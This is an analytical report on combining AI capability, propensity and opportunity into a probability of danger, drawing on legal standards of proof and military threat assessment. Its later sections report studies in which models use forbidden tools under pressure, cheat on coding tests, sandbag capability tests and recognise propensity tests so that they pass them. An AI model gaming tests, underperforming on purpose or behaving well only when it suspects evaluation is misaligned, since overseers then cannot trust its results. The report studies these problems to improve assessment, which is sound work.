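If the mixed cases are impossible, the probability that both claims are true is 0.7, and the odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.3. So 5.4 isn't the odds of the plaintiff's case under either assumption. The ratio of "all hold" to "none holds" also becomes more misleading as the number of elements grows. With ten independent elements, each with a probability of 0.6, "all hold" is 58 times as probable as "none holds", but the probability that all ten hold is only 0.6%.

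The worm calculation shows how the rest of the probability is divided among the other combinations. With priors of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, "all hold" starts at 0.02 and "none holds" at 0.27. One alarming test result for each condition raises the odds of "all hold" against "none holds" a thousandfold, from 2:27 to 2,000:27, or about 74 to 1. The table gives the probabilities of all eight combinations after the three tests.

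| Conditions that hold | Probability | How many times as probable "all hold" is |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, propensity and opportunity | 0.416 | 1 |
| Capability and opportunity | 0.374 | 1.1 |
| Capability and propensity | 0.062 | 6.7 |
| Capability only | 0.056 | 7.4 |
| Propensity and opportunity | 0.042 | 10 |
| Opportunity only | 0.037 | 11.1 |
| Propensity only | 0.006 | 66.7 |
| None | 0.006 | 74.1 |

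Multiplying the three likelihood ratios gives the 74 to 1, which compares the first row with the last. It leaves out the six rows between them, which hold 58% of the probability. The serious alternative to danger is a model that could write a worm and would have the opportunity but wouldn't try, and danger is only 1.1 times as probable as that.

Cheng's rule and that of Aitken and colleagues are more careful, because they compare the claim with every row. But when the elements are independent, both are equivalent to the "each element" rule. The odds between "all hold" and a story in which only propensity fails are the odds of propensity, 10 to 9. So the claim is more probable than each rival exactly when every element is above 0.5. In the worm case every element is, so danger is more probable than each of its seven rivals, even though its probability is only 0.416. The Stanford Encyclopedia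 of Philosophy reports Urbaniak's similar objection that Cheng's list of rivals leaves out "not (A and B)". That is the rival that matters in court, because a defendant doesn't have to choose a single way of not being liable. Defence lawyers can argue both that their client wasn't careless and that any carelessness did no harm.

Aitken and colleagues also suggest comparing the claim's probability with its prior instead of with 0.5. In an example they take from Cheng, the evidence raises the probability of one element from 0.5 to 0.9 and of the other from 0.2 to 0.4. The probability of the whole claim rises from 0.10 to 0.36, so the evidence clearly favours the plaintiff. This repeats Dawid's point, and the comparison is a sound measure of support. They tentatively suggest it as a standard for civil verdicts too, but that would be very generous to plaintiffs, because a claim whose probability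 rose from one in a thousand to two in a thousand would succeed.

### One threshold for the whole or one for each element

A court has to choose between applying its threshold to each element and applying it to the whole claim. Suppose there are 1,000 negligence suits, each with three independent elements that each have a probability of 0.6. If the court applies a threshold of 0.5 to each element, all 1,000 plaintiffs win, including 784 who should have lost. If it applies the threshold to the whole claim, all 1,000 lose, including 216 who should have won. The second rule makes far fewer mistakes, but all of them harm plaintiffs.

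Any claim that passes a threshold as a whole also passes it on each element, so applying the same threshold to each element instead of the whole can only add verdicts for the claimant, some deserved and some not. In criminal cases, the extra verdicts are convictions. If a prosecutor proves each of five independent elements to a probability of 0.9, the probability of guilt is 0.59, and an instruction like Idaho's would convict about 410 innocent people in 1,000 such trials. The true number should be lower because the elements of a real murder charge depend on one another. Schwartz and Sober still find it noteworthy that these instructions are more common in criminal cases than in civil ones, but they want evidence about how juries behave before anyone rewrites the instructions.

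Applying a probability threshold to the whole claim can look harsh. If the elements are independent and equally probable, each has to reach 0.84 when there are four, and 0.93 when there are ten. But a strong element can also make up for a weak one. Stefaniak and Urbaniak calculate that a plaintiff who needs 0.51 overall on two elements, and has one at 0.8, needs about 0.64 on the other. If the first is only at 0.6, the second has to reach 0.85.

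The element rule also makes verdicts depend on how the list of elements is drafted. If fault and causation each have a probability of 0.6, both pass. Merging them into a single element, "the defendant's fault caused the harm", lowers the probability to 0.36 if the two are independent, so the claim fails on the same evidence. An assessor could change a result in the same way by splitting opportunity into "has network access" and "the monitor would miss it".

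The costs of the two kinds of mistake give another reason to apply the threshold to the whole. Stefaniak and Urbaniak set out the reasoning behind Cheng's rule. Let c₁ be the cost of wrongly finding for the plaintiff and c₂ the cost of wrongly finding for the defendant. If the only alternative to the claim is that it is false, finding for the plaintiff has the lower expected cost when

Pr(claim) / Pr(not-claim) > c₁ / c₂

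If wrongly finding a defendant liable is as bad as wrongly finding them not liable, this gives the civil threshold of 0.5. How bad an error is depends on whether the defendant is liable, not on which element failed, so the threshold applies to the whole claim.

For an AI system, the two kinds of error are unlikely to be equally bad. If missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, a company should restrict a model whenever Pr(D) is above 0.05. After the three alarming capability tests in the worm calculation, capability was at 0.999, propensity at 0.1 and opportunity at 0.4. Applying the 0.05 threshold to each condition separately would restrict that model, although Pr(D) is only 0.04. A company that applied the civil standard, requiring each condition to pass 0.5, would make the opposite mistake. It would leave a model unrestricted if each of three independent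 conditions had a probability of 0.45, even though Pr(D) would be 0.09, nearly twice the threshold.

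## Capability and intent in military threat assessment

Police look for a suspect who had the means, motive and opportunity to commit a crime. Intelligence analysts ask similar questions about foreign states, but they have to answer before anything has happened. The best-known summary of their approach is J. David Singer's 1958 formula, mentioned earlier:

threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

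Intelligence agencies were assessing both capability and intent before Singer made the idea memorable by writing it as an equation. *Rethinking Threat* (Vandepeer, 2011) reports that British agencies were assessing other states' capabilities and intentions by 1928, and that the CIA used both words in the title of a 1950 estimate of the Soviet Union.

Singer's paper was about Cold War disarmament. It treated perceived threat as the product of capability and intent, so taking away a state's weapons would remove the perceived threat even if its leaders stayed hostile. Greenhough recounts in *The origin of threat assessment* that Singer wanted states to hand their weapons to the United Nations instead of dismantling them. The proposal did not catch on, and Greenhough argues that the threat eventually disappeared because the fall of the Soviet Union removed the intent.

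The words "perception" and "estimated" mean that the formula describes how threatening a state looks to the people assessing it, which may differ from how likely it is to attack. The political scientist Richard Betts left both words out in 1998, writing of capabilities and intentions that "if either one is zero, the threat is zero". Britain and France could destroy dozens of American cities with submarine-launched missiles but have no intention of doing so. Betts thought Libya or Iran might well attempt a nuclear attack if they could, but they lacked the capability. The rule applies only to deliberate attacks. In 1962 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee warned that a mechanical or electrical fault might launch a missile.

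Later writers added more factors. In 2004 Richard Pilch included the target's vulnerability in a formula for bioterrorism, and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation multiplied intent and capability by opportunity. Vandepeer points out that opportunity is hard to assess because it depends on the circumstances of both the attacker and the target. Pilch's formula reduced to capability, because the United States, as an open society, was plainly vulnerable, and Pilch thought that analysts had to assume intent because they couldn't determine it. Shevlane and colleagues offered AI developers the same shortcut in 2023.

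### Probabilities and scores

Vandepeer treats Singer's formula as a framework for analysts' thinking, and doesn't claim that they calculate with it. People who put numbers into such formulas often use scores, such as 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high. Multiplying these scores can rank threats in the wrong order, even though it looks like multiplying probabilities.

Suppose an agency scores any probability below one third as 1, any between one third and two thirds as 2, and any higher as 3. It is assessing two armed groups, and capability and intent are independent for each group.

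| Group | Capability | Intent | Scores | Product of scores | Sum of scores | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3 and 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.285 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.123 |

Group A is more than twice as likely as group B to have both the capability and the intent, but group B gets the higher product. The small difference in intent, from 0.30 to 0.35, doubles the intent score, while the large difference in capability only changes the capability score from 3 to 2. The scale also loses the attractive feature of Singer's formula, that the product can be zero, because its lowest score is 1. Britain, with a capability of 3 and an intent of 1, would therefore get the same threat score for the United States as group A.

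Some versions of the formula add the factors instead. Vandepeer cites one from the Idaho National Laboratory in which threat is capability plus intent plus opportunity. Adding probabilities would be a mistake, since a state with a capability of 1 and no intent would still score 1. But adding scores can be correct if they work like logarithms. If scores of 1, 2 and 3 stand for probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, then the pairs "3 and 1" and "2 and 2" both represent a joint probability of 0.01, and both add up to 4. Multiplying those scores would give 3 and 4, even though the probabilities are equal. So an assessor needs to know what the scores stand for before combining them.

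Even real probabilities can mislead when multiplied if they depend on each other. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticises methods for protecting American infrastructure based on that product, including one used by the Department of Homeland Security. Any such product can understate the risk because attackers look for weak targets. Imagine two depots, each with a guard on half of all nights, where a raid succeeds only if the guard is away. The chance of a raid this year is 0.10 at the first depot and 0.12 at the second. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.05 and 0.06, so the second depot seems to need more protection. But if the first depot's raiders watch the gate and come only when the guard is away, the chance of a successful raid there is 0.10.

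### Which judgement is less certain

Intent is usually harder to judge than capability. Lin, in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace*, notes that this is especially true where capability takes a long time to build, and that intent can change faster. An army, for example, takes years to assemble and shows up in satellite photographs, while a leader can change plans overnight. Hriar Cabayan, a US defence official, wrote in the foreword to *From the Mind to the Feet* (Kuznar, Astorino-Courtois and Canna, 2011) that almost everyone agrees intent is essential, but that no coherent body of research addresses it.

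Terrorists' capability may be harder to assess than their intent, since a single person with nuclear material is much harder to find than a missile base. Mike McConnell, then the US Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate in 2007 that capability had been easy to assess in the Cold War and intent difficult, but that with terrorists the intent was clear and the capability was the challenge.

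Software can be just as hard to assess. Lin's example is the Slammer worm of 2003, which infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes even though a faulty random number generator slowed it down. Only someone who inspected the code could have known that the worm was capable of spreading faster. Capability is easier to judge than intent mainly when it consists of large, countable objects.

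When analysts have little information, they tend to assume the worst. Lin quotes President Lyndon Johnson, who said in 1967 that satellite photographs had shown American guesses about enemy missiles to be "way off", and that the country had been building things it didn't need.

Vandepeer's main criticism of Singer's formula is that it assumes analysts already know whom they are assessing. That is reasonable for states, but not for terrorist groups. Analysts may not know that a group exists, and then they can't estimate its capability or intent. In 2006 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that her agency and the police were dealing with more than 1,600 identified individuals. A year later the number had risen, and her successor believed there were about as many again whom the service didn't know about.

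Capability and intent are also hard to separate for such groups, because an attack is often the evidence for both. Vandepeer discusses the 2004 bombing of the Australian embassy in Jakarta, which one study cited as proof that the Islamist group Jemaah Islamiyah could still carry out major bombings. The same study left the group's intent uncertain, because the attack fell well short if the aim was to kill many embassy staff. A successful attack also doesn't always mean that another is likely. Suicide bombers die in the attack and security tightens afterwards, so a group may be less capable just after an attack than it was before.

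### Ukraine in 2022

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, American and British agencies were right about intent but wrong about relative military strength. They warned of an attack months ahead, as Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024) describe in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*. Satellite images and other sources showed troops gathering on the border, but Russia might have sent them only to frighten Ukraine. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, explains that to judge intent, analysts have to look for actions an adversary wouldn't take unless it meant to invade. Gustafson and colleagues mention some likely examples. Russia moved medical supplies, including blood, towards the border, and units that had come to Belarus for an exercise stayed there with large stocks of ammunition.

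The agencies didn't claim to know that President Vladimir Putin had decided to attack. The Intercept (2022) reported that the CIA was still saying in January that he hadn't, and that, according to current and former officials, he made the final decision only just before the invasion. The agencies' work was still a qualified success, because in January there was apparently no decision to discover, and the good evidence of serious planning was enough to justify a warning.

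The forecasts of the fighting were much less accurate. Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalls hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four to five days. American officials had expected an invasion to kill between 3,000 and 10,000 Russian soldiers. By August 2023, with the war having lasted far longer than they expected, they put the number at 120,000. O'Brien, in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, finds the experts' certainty as remarkable as their mistake. He also argues that pessimism about Ukraine's chances limited the military aid it received before the invasion.

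Gustafson and colleagues suggest that the error arose partly because analysts are good at counting tanks and aircraft, but only a battle can test training, morale and command. Lin had similarly written ten years earlier that analysts who consider an adversary's capabilities but not its skill in using them have to assume that it will make no mistakes. Analysts also misjudged the target, Ukraine. Scott Berrier, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted that he had questioned its will to fight and that this was "a bad assessment".

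French military intelligence made a different mistake. It saw the same build-up but doubted that Russia would try to conquer Ukraine, because the cost would be, in the words of France's chief of defence staff, "monstrous". The French were right about the cost, but Russia's leaders didn't expect it to be so high, and they invaded. In October 2021 American officials believed that the Russians thought they could take Kyiv in 72 hours, and some of the invading troops packed dress uniforms for a victory parade. Russia's intent therefore depended on the capability Putin believed it had, rather than on its actual capability. An analyst who correctly lowered the estimate of Russia's strength would have had no reason to lower the estimate of its intent unless the Kremlin had also lowered its own estimate of Russia's strength.

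### Evidence that either condition could explain

A troop build-up makes it more likely both that a state can invade and that it intends to. In 1978 Raymond Garthoff criticised American estimates for usually treating Soviet military development as a sign of hostile intent. Even where that inference is fair, an analyst who uses the same build-up to estimate both capability and intent, and then multiplies the two estimates, counts it twice.

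The example of the worm-writing model shows how large the error can be. It leaves out opportunity for now and keeps the independent priors of 0.5 for capability and 0.1 for propensity. A reviewer finds a self-copying script among the model's files. A capable model might have written it for an ordinary job, such as installing software on many machines. A model with a propensity to release worms might have written it even if it couldn't make a working worm. Suppose the probability that the reviewer would find such a script is 0.6 if the model has the capability, the propensity or both, and 0.1 if it has neither.

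| Conditions that hold | Prior | Probability of the script | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and propensity | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.030 | 0.08 |
| Capability only | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.270 | 0.72 |
| Propensity only | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.030 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.12 |

The entries in the fourth column add up to 0.375, and dividing each by this total gives the joint posterior in the last column. Adding the two rows in which capability holds gives its marginal posterior, 0.80, which is the probability of capability whether or not propensity also holds. The marginal posterior of propensity is 0.16. The product of the two is 0.128, but the probability that both hold, given in the first row, is only 0.080.

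The product is too high by a factor of 1.6. The script is equally probable whether one condition holds or both do, so finding it multiplies the probability of capability, of propensity and of the pair by the same ratio, 0.6/0.375 = 1.6. Multiplying the marginal posteriors applies that ratio twice:

0.05 × 1.6 × 1.6 = 0.128

Multiplying probability ratios across conditions was safe in the earlier calculation because each test responded to only one condition. Here the assessor should start with the 0.80 for capability and then ask how probable propensity is if the model is capable. Capability is enough to explain the script, so the probability of propensity stays at its prior of 0.10, and the probability of both is 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.080. If the model were not capable, the probability of propensity would be 0.40.

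The difference could change a decision. With the earlier probability of 0.4 for opportunity, Pr(D) is 0.032, but counting the script twice makes it 0.051. A company that restricts any model with a Pr(D) above 0.05 would restrict this one by mistake. (Evidence that depends on two conditions can also err towards safety, as when a model behaves well in a test only because it is too weak to misbehave.)

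Finding more scripts would not help much. Even an unlimited number could only rule out the last row of the table, so the probability of both conditions could not rise above 0.05/0.55, or 0.091, while the product of the marginal posteriors would rise towards 0.165.

A single alarming result from a propensity test, with a likelihood ratio of 10, would however raise the probability that both conditions hold from 0.08 to 0.33. It would also lower the probability of capability from 0.80 to 0.62, because the model's propensity would become a more likely explanation for the script.

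## An experiment measuring propensity alongside capability

The worm calculations assumed a propensity test whose results don't depend on capability. Such a test is hard to build because a model can fail a task either because it lacks the skill or because some tendency interferes. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried to measure capability and propensity separately, using a different mathematical curve for each. They then checked whether the two measurements together predict a model's results better than capability alone.

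### A rising curve and a hill

Their capability curve comes from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. Each question, or item, has a difficulty b, and each model has an ability θ. The probability that the model succeeds is

Pr(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty. The parameter a sets how steeply the curve rises.

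For a propensity, θ is a position on a scale, for instance from −3 (extremely risk-seeking) to +3 (extremely risk-averse). Each item now has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the curve is a product of two logistics:

Pr(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

The first logistic drops towards zero when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second when it has too much, so the curve is shaped like a hill. The other two terms are a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)², where r is half the distance between the limits. They make the probability exactly 1 at the midpoint and keep it close to 0.5 at either limit.

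One item offers a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the $30 gamble is the right answer. A reckless model chooses the $500 gamble and a slightly overcautious one takes the $10, so the limits are −3 and 1. With a = 1, the formula gives a success probability of 1 for a model at −1, 0.90 at 0, 0.54 at +1 and 0.04 at +3.

The further apart an item's limits are, the stronger a bias can be without causing a wrong choice. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. If the upper limit is infinite, the second logistic is always 1 and the formula becomes the capability curve, so capability is the special case in which no level is too high.

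This product, which is easy to confuse with the one in Pr(D), multiplies the two sides of a single propensity rather than a capability by a propensity.

### Easy questions and steered models

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built sets of multiple-choice items for four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and giving opinions on things one knows nothing about (ultracrepidarianism). Each set has about 250 items according to the paper, but around 350 according to its appendix.

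The items are deliberately easy. In one, a researcher can apply for a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515. Nearly any model can work out that $500 is the best choice, so a model that picks the gamble is probably inclined to gamble. On a hard question, the same wrong answer might just result from bad arithmetic. Neither a cautious nor a reckless model has a reason to pick the $400 option, which is included to lower the score of a model that guesses.

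The team tested twelve models, mostly small open ones, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. They used system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to push each model to seven levels of each propensity. In the +2 prompt for risk aversion, for example, they told the model to take the safer option unless the risky one was worth more than twice as much. They also ran each model without a system prompt. GPT-4.1 had assigned limits to each item from a written rubric. A model's measured propensity is the θ that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable, given those limits.

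The prompts mostly worked. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the level set in the prompt correlated with the measured level at 0.9 or higher. Most of the exceptions involved introversion. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, gave a stranger result. It scored −2.79 on risk (very reckless) without a prompt, but +1.33 when told to have no systematic preference. A model this small may be bad at comparing gambles, in which case even easy items don't fully separate propensity from capability.

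### What propensity added to the predictions

The prediction test used 360 different items, each a question paired with a passage of text. Half of the questions could be answered from the passage. For the other half, the right response was to say that the passage didn't contain the answer. Success therefore took both reading skill and a willingness to admit ignorance. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues ran ten models at three levels of ultracrepidarianism, and labelled each item with 18 capability demands and its limits on the four propensities. A random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, then used these labels to predict which items a model would get right.

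They scored the predictions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the forest gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to a randomly chosen item that the model got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Level set by the prompt | Capability labels only | Plus ultracrepidarianism | Plus all four propensities |
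|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (holds back) | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| 0 | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| +2 (overreaches) | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

Adding propensity improved the average at every level, but only slightly. The forest put roughly two more of every 100 such pairs of items in the right order. In 5 of the 27 individual results the paper lists, the capability labels alone did best.

The second prediction test used six existing benchmarks that weren't designed with propensities in mind, including questions from the LSAT and the SAT. When the forest had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, propensity labels added only 0.0015 to the AUROC, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). When it was tested on a benchmark it had never seen, they added 0.019, and 10 of 12 models showed a gain (p = 0.0068). Predicting results on unseen benchmarks is closer to an assessor's problem, since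 deployment always brings tasks that weren't in the tests. But all 12 models answered the same questions, so the finding depends on only six datasets.

The experiment also gives some support for the hill shape. The team replaced each item's two limits with their midpoint, which removes the information about how much bias the item tolerates. On the 360 items, predictions got worse in all six versions of this comparison, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

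These results support the modest claim that propensity labels contain information about a model's success that capability labels leave out. They are much weaker evidence about danger, because the experiment measured success on a task rather than harm. Preferring red cars is also very different from releasing a worm, and a tendency induced by a prompt may not behave like one acquired in training.

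The experiment also did not test whether probabilities of capability and propensity should be multiplied. It used a random forest, which can combine its inputs in almost any way, and those inputs described the questions, not the model. A direct test would multiply each model's capability curve by its propensity curve, item by item, and compare the result with other ways of combining them.

### Do more capable models have worse propensities?

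Multiplying separate probabilities for C and P also assumes that the two are independent. The product would understate the danger if more capable models tended to behave worse, and overstate it if they tended to behave better. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues didn't study how the two are related, but several researchers have compared harmful or forbidden behaviour across models of different ability.

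*PropensityBench*, the source of the correlation of 0.10 mentioned earlier, gave 12 models a safe tool that always returned an error and a forbidden tool that worked. It then sent them increasingly urgent messages about matters such as deadlines and lost revenue. OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5% of scenarios, the lowest share, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 79.0%, the highest. A figure caption in the paper describes more capable models as behaving slightly worse, while the text describes them as behaving slightly better. This inconsistency hardly matters because, with only 12 models, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6.

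A larger sample gives a similar result. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges and recorded how often they tried to cheat, for example by searching the web for a published solution. With no instruction against cheating, models tried it on 33% of tasks on average. Across models, these rates have a correlation of about 0.2 with the number of challenges solved honestly under the strictest instructions. The correlation falls to about 0.08 without one model, DeepSeek-R1, which never cheated and solved almost nothing.

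The best evidence that capability and propensity are not independent comes from *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which gave models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the strongest of them, cheated on 54% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. This is plausible, since finding a way to cheat takes skill. But the newer, more capable Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the pattern doesn't hold within every model family.

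Differences between developers look larger than any general trend. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tried the same idea on recent models with very simple programs, such as one that checks for palindromes. Two Claude models never cheated, GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of runs, and one other model cheated every time. Coding skill can hardly explain such a wide range on tasks this easy. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misaligned actions by AI agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of cases on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in almost none. Both models are capable, so the difference probably has more to do with how their developers trained them than with capability.

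A single correlation can also hide opposite trends. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) compared standard models with versions that reason at length before answering. The reasoning versions deceived people much less often, but their rate of open misbehaviour rose to around 80%. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) sorted 23 models into four capability groups and varied 12 features of the test situations. More capable models seemed to react more strongly to a conflict between their goals and people's. However, strategic features as a whole, such as threats of replacement or human review, did not become more or less influential as capability rose. The researchers caution that comparing models is difficult, partly because the models differ in training and in how readily they notice a test.

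### Circumstances that change a propensity

Propensity also depends on what other options a model has. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, adapted the two-tool setup of *PropensityBench* to test seven open models. In one condition the normal tool worked after a short wait, and in another it failed permanently. Models used the risky tool more often after permanent failure in 18 of 21 combinations of model and scenario. Most of the models called the normal tool when it was available, so their use of the risky tool wasn't due to an inability to use the normal one.

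Qi and colleagues classify this as an effect of opportunity. In this report's terms, it is closer to a change of circumstances, since the risky tool was available throughout. Either way, an assessor can't measure propensity in a setting where the proper route works and multiply it by the opportunities in a setting where that route is blocked.

Ozer and Nti also found that pressure had mixed effects. When models were asked what they would do in a described dilemma, each step of pressure raised the odds of choosing a shortcut by 40%. In the coding tasks, however, the effect of pressure on cheating was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In *PropensityBench* the safe tool never worked, so models that received more pressure messages had also seen it fail more often. Some of the apparent effect of pressure may therefore come from having no safe way to finish the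 task.

The wording of instructions can matter just as much. Ozer and Nti added one sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it, and none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. Much of the earlier cheating may therefore have been a way to resolve conflicting instructions. P then describes a model together with its instructions, and an assessor may need a new estimate when the instructions change.

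### How far to trust independence

Small correlations are less reassuring than they look, because even a modest one can change the answer when P is improbable. With the earlier priors of 0.5 for capability and 0.1 for propensity, independence gives a probability of 0.05 that both hold. For two yes-or-no conditions with correlation ρ, the general formula is

Pr(C and P) = 0.5 × 0.1 + ρ × √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.05 + 0.15ρ

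A correlation of 0.1 raises the probability to 0.065, which is 30% more. At these priors ρ can't go beyond one third in either direction, where the probability reaches 0 or 0.1. The range of correlations compatible with the 12 models in *PropensityBench* covers all of these values. (The comparison is rough, because that correlation is between scores and not between yes-or-no conditions.)

An assessor who knows only how capable a model is can still reasonably start by assuming that capability and propensity are independent, since no trend holds across the studies. That assumption is a poor basis for a final estimate, because most of these studies measure general ability or coding skill, not a specific harmful skill. Knowing which developer made the model is also more useful for estimating propensity than knowing its capability score. The safer calculation is again Pr(C) × Pr(P | C), with the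 second factor estimated from equally capable models, preferably from the same family and working under similar instructions.

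## Tests whose results depend on another condition

Even if capability and propensity are independent, the result of a test for one can depend on the other. A capable model may recognise a propensity test and behave well in it, and a model with a harmful propensity may sandbag on a capability test, deliberately doing worse than it could. Models with both the capability and the propensity therefore get reassuring results too often, and these are the models an assessor most wants to find.

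Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be under test. Propensity is about what a model does in circumstances it will actually meet, so a model that behaves well only when it notices a test still has a propensity to behave badly.

Either condition could explain the self-copying script, so multiplying their separate probabilities overestimated the probability that both held. Evaluation awareness and sandbagging make that probability look too low, which is the more dangerous mistake.

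### A propensity test that capable models recognise

This example keeps the independent priors of 0.5 for capability and 0.1 for propensity, and leaves opportunity aside for now. The assessor puts the model in a staged company network where it could release a worm, and the model does nothing harmful.

Suppose this clean result has a probability of 0.95 if the model lacks the propensity, whether or not it is capable. If the model has the propensity but not the capability, the probability is 0.2, because it usually makes a clumsy, visible attempt. If it has both, the probability is 0.9, because a model good enough to write a worm can often tell that the network is fake. These numbers are invented, like the priors. Treating writing worms and spotting tests as one ability is also a simplification.

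| Conditions that hold | Prior | Probability of a clean result | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and propensity | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0450 | 0.049 |
| Capability only | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.4275 | 0.470 |
| Propensity only | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.0100 | 0.011 |
| Neither | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.4275 | 0.470 |

The posteriors come from the fourth column in the same way as for the self-copying script. The probability of propensity falls from 10% to 6.0%, but the probability that the model has both capability and propensity falls only from 5.0% to 4.9%.

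Nearly all the models that a pass rules out couldn't have written a worm anyway. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 have the propensity without the capability, and the test exposes 40 of them. Another 50 have both, and the test exposes 5.

Multiplying the marginal posteriors gives 0.519 × 0.060, or 3.1%, which is more than a third too low. The product is too low because the 6.0% averages over capable and incapable models. Among capable models, the probability of propensity is 0.049/0.519, or 9.5%, almost what it was before the test.

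An alarming result would be nearly as uninformative about whether both conditions hold. It would raise the probability of propensity to 50%, but the probability of both conditions would reach only 5.6%.

The answer depends heavily on the 0.9. If capable models with the propensity were no better at recognising the test than incapable ones, that number would be 0.2, and a clean result would lower the probability of the pair to 1.1%. If the number were 0.5, a clean result would lower the probability to 2.8%.

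### A capability test that badly inclined models fail on purpose

In another example with the same priors, the model fails a capability test. An incapable model fails with probability 0.95, whatever its propensity. A capable model without the propensity tries its best and fails with probability 0.1. A capable model with the propensity sometimes sandbags, so it fails with probability 0.6.

| Conditions that hold | Prior | Probability of failing | Prior × probability | Posterior |
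|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and propensity | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.0300 | 0.055 |
| Capability only | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.0450 | 0.082 |
| Propensity only | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.086 |
| Neither | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.4275 | 0.777 |

The probability of capability falls from 50% to 14%, as expected after a failure, but the probability of the pair rises from 5.0% to 5.5%. Multiplying the marginals gives 0.136 × 0.141, or 1.9%, about a third of the correct 5.5%.

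The rise looks odd until we compare the pair with the average model. By Bayes' theorem, a result multiplies the probability of any combination by

Pr(result | combination) / Pr(result)

Capable models with the propensity fail the task 60% of the time. The average model fails 55% of the time, largely because half of all models can't do the task. The ratio of these rates is 1.09, so a failure makes the combination of capability and propensity slightly more probable. A result makes a combination less probable only if models with that combination produce the result less often than the average model does.

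In the worm calculation, reassuring capability tests could push Pr(D) towards zero, but with this much sandbagging they no longer can. If a model fails the capability test and gives a clean propensity result, and the two tests' errors are otherwise independent, the probability of capability is 14% and that of propensity is 7.5%. The probability that the model has both is 5.6%, not the 1.1% given by multiplying the two. With the earlier probability of 0.4 for opportunity, Pr(D) is 2.2%, slightly higher than the 2% the assessor started with. Multiplying all three separate probabilities would have given 0.4%.

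### When multiplying the separate probabilities is safe

When a test's result depends on another condition, interpreting it requires a table of joint probabilities, with a row and a likelihood for each combination of conditions. With capability, propensity and opportunity all included, the table has eight rows.

There is an exact rule for when an assessor can skip the table. If C and P are independent before the test, multiplying their marginal posteriors after a result E gives the right answer exactly when

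Pr(E | C and P) × Pr(E | neither) = Pr(E | C only) × Pr(E | P only)

Two yes-or-no conditions are independent exactly when the probability that both hold, times the probability that neither holds, equals the probability that only the first holds times the probability that only the second holds. Independent priors satisfy this equation, so the posteriors also satisfy it whenever the likelihoods of the test result in those four cases do.

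A test that responds to only one condition always meets the rule. So does a test where each condition changes the probability of the result by a fixed factor, whether or not the other condition holds. For example, if each condition doubles the probability, a result might have a probability of 0.2 with neither condition, 0.4 with either one alone, and 0.8 with both.

Dividing the left side of the rule by the right shows whether the product of the marginals is too low (a ratio above 1) or too high (a ratio below 1). The ratio is 4.5 for the clean propensity result, 6 for the failed capability test, and one sixth for the self-copying script. When tests have independent errors, their ratios multiply, so the two reassuring results together have a ratio of 27. Distortions can also cancel, as those from the script and the failed capability test happen to do, but this can't be relied on.

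The smaller marginal probability is still an upper limit on the joint probability. After the two reassuring results it is 7.5%, which is higher than the true joint probability of 5.6% but a much safer estimate than the 1.1% obtained by multiplying the marginals.

### How often current models suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026 and published findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

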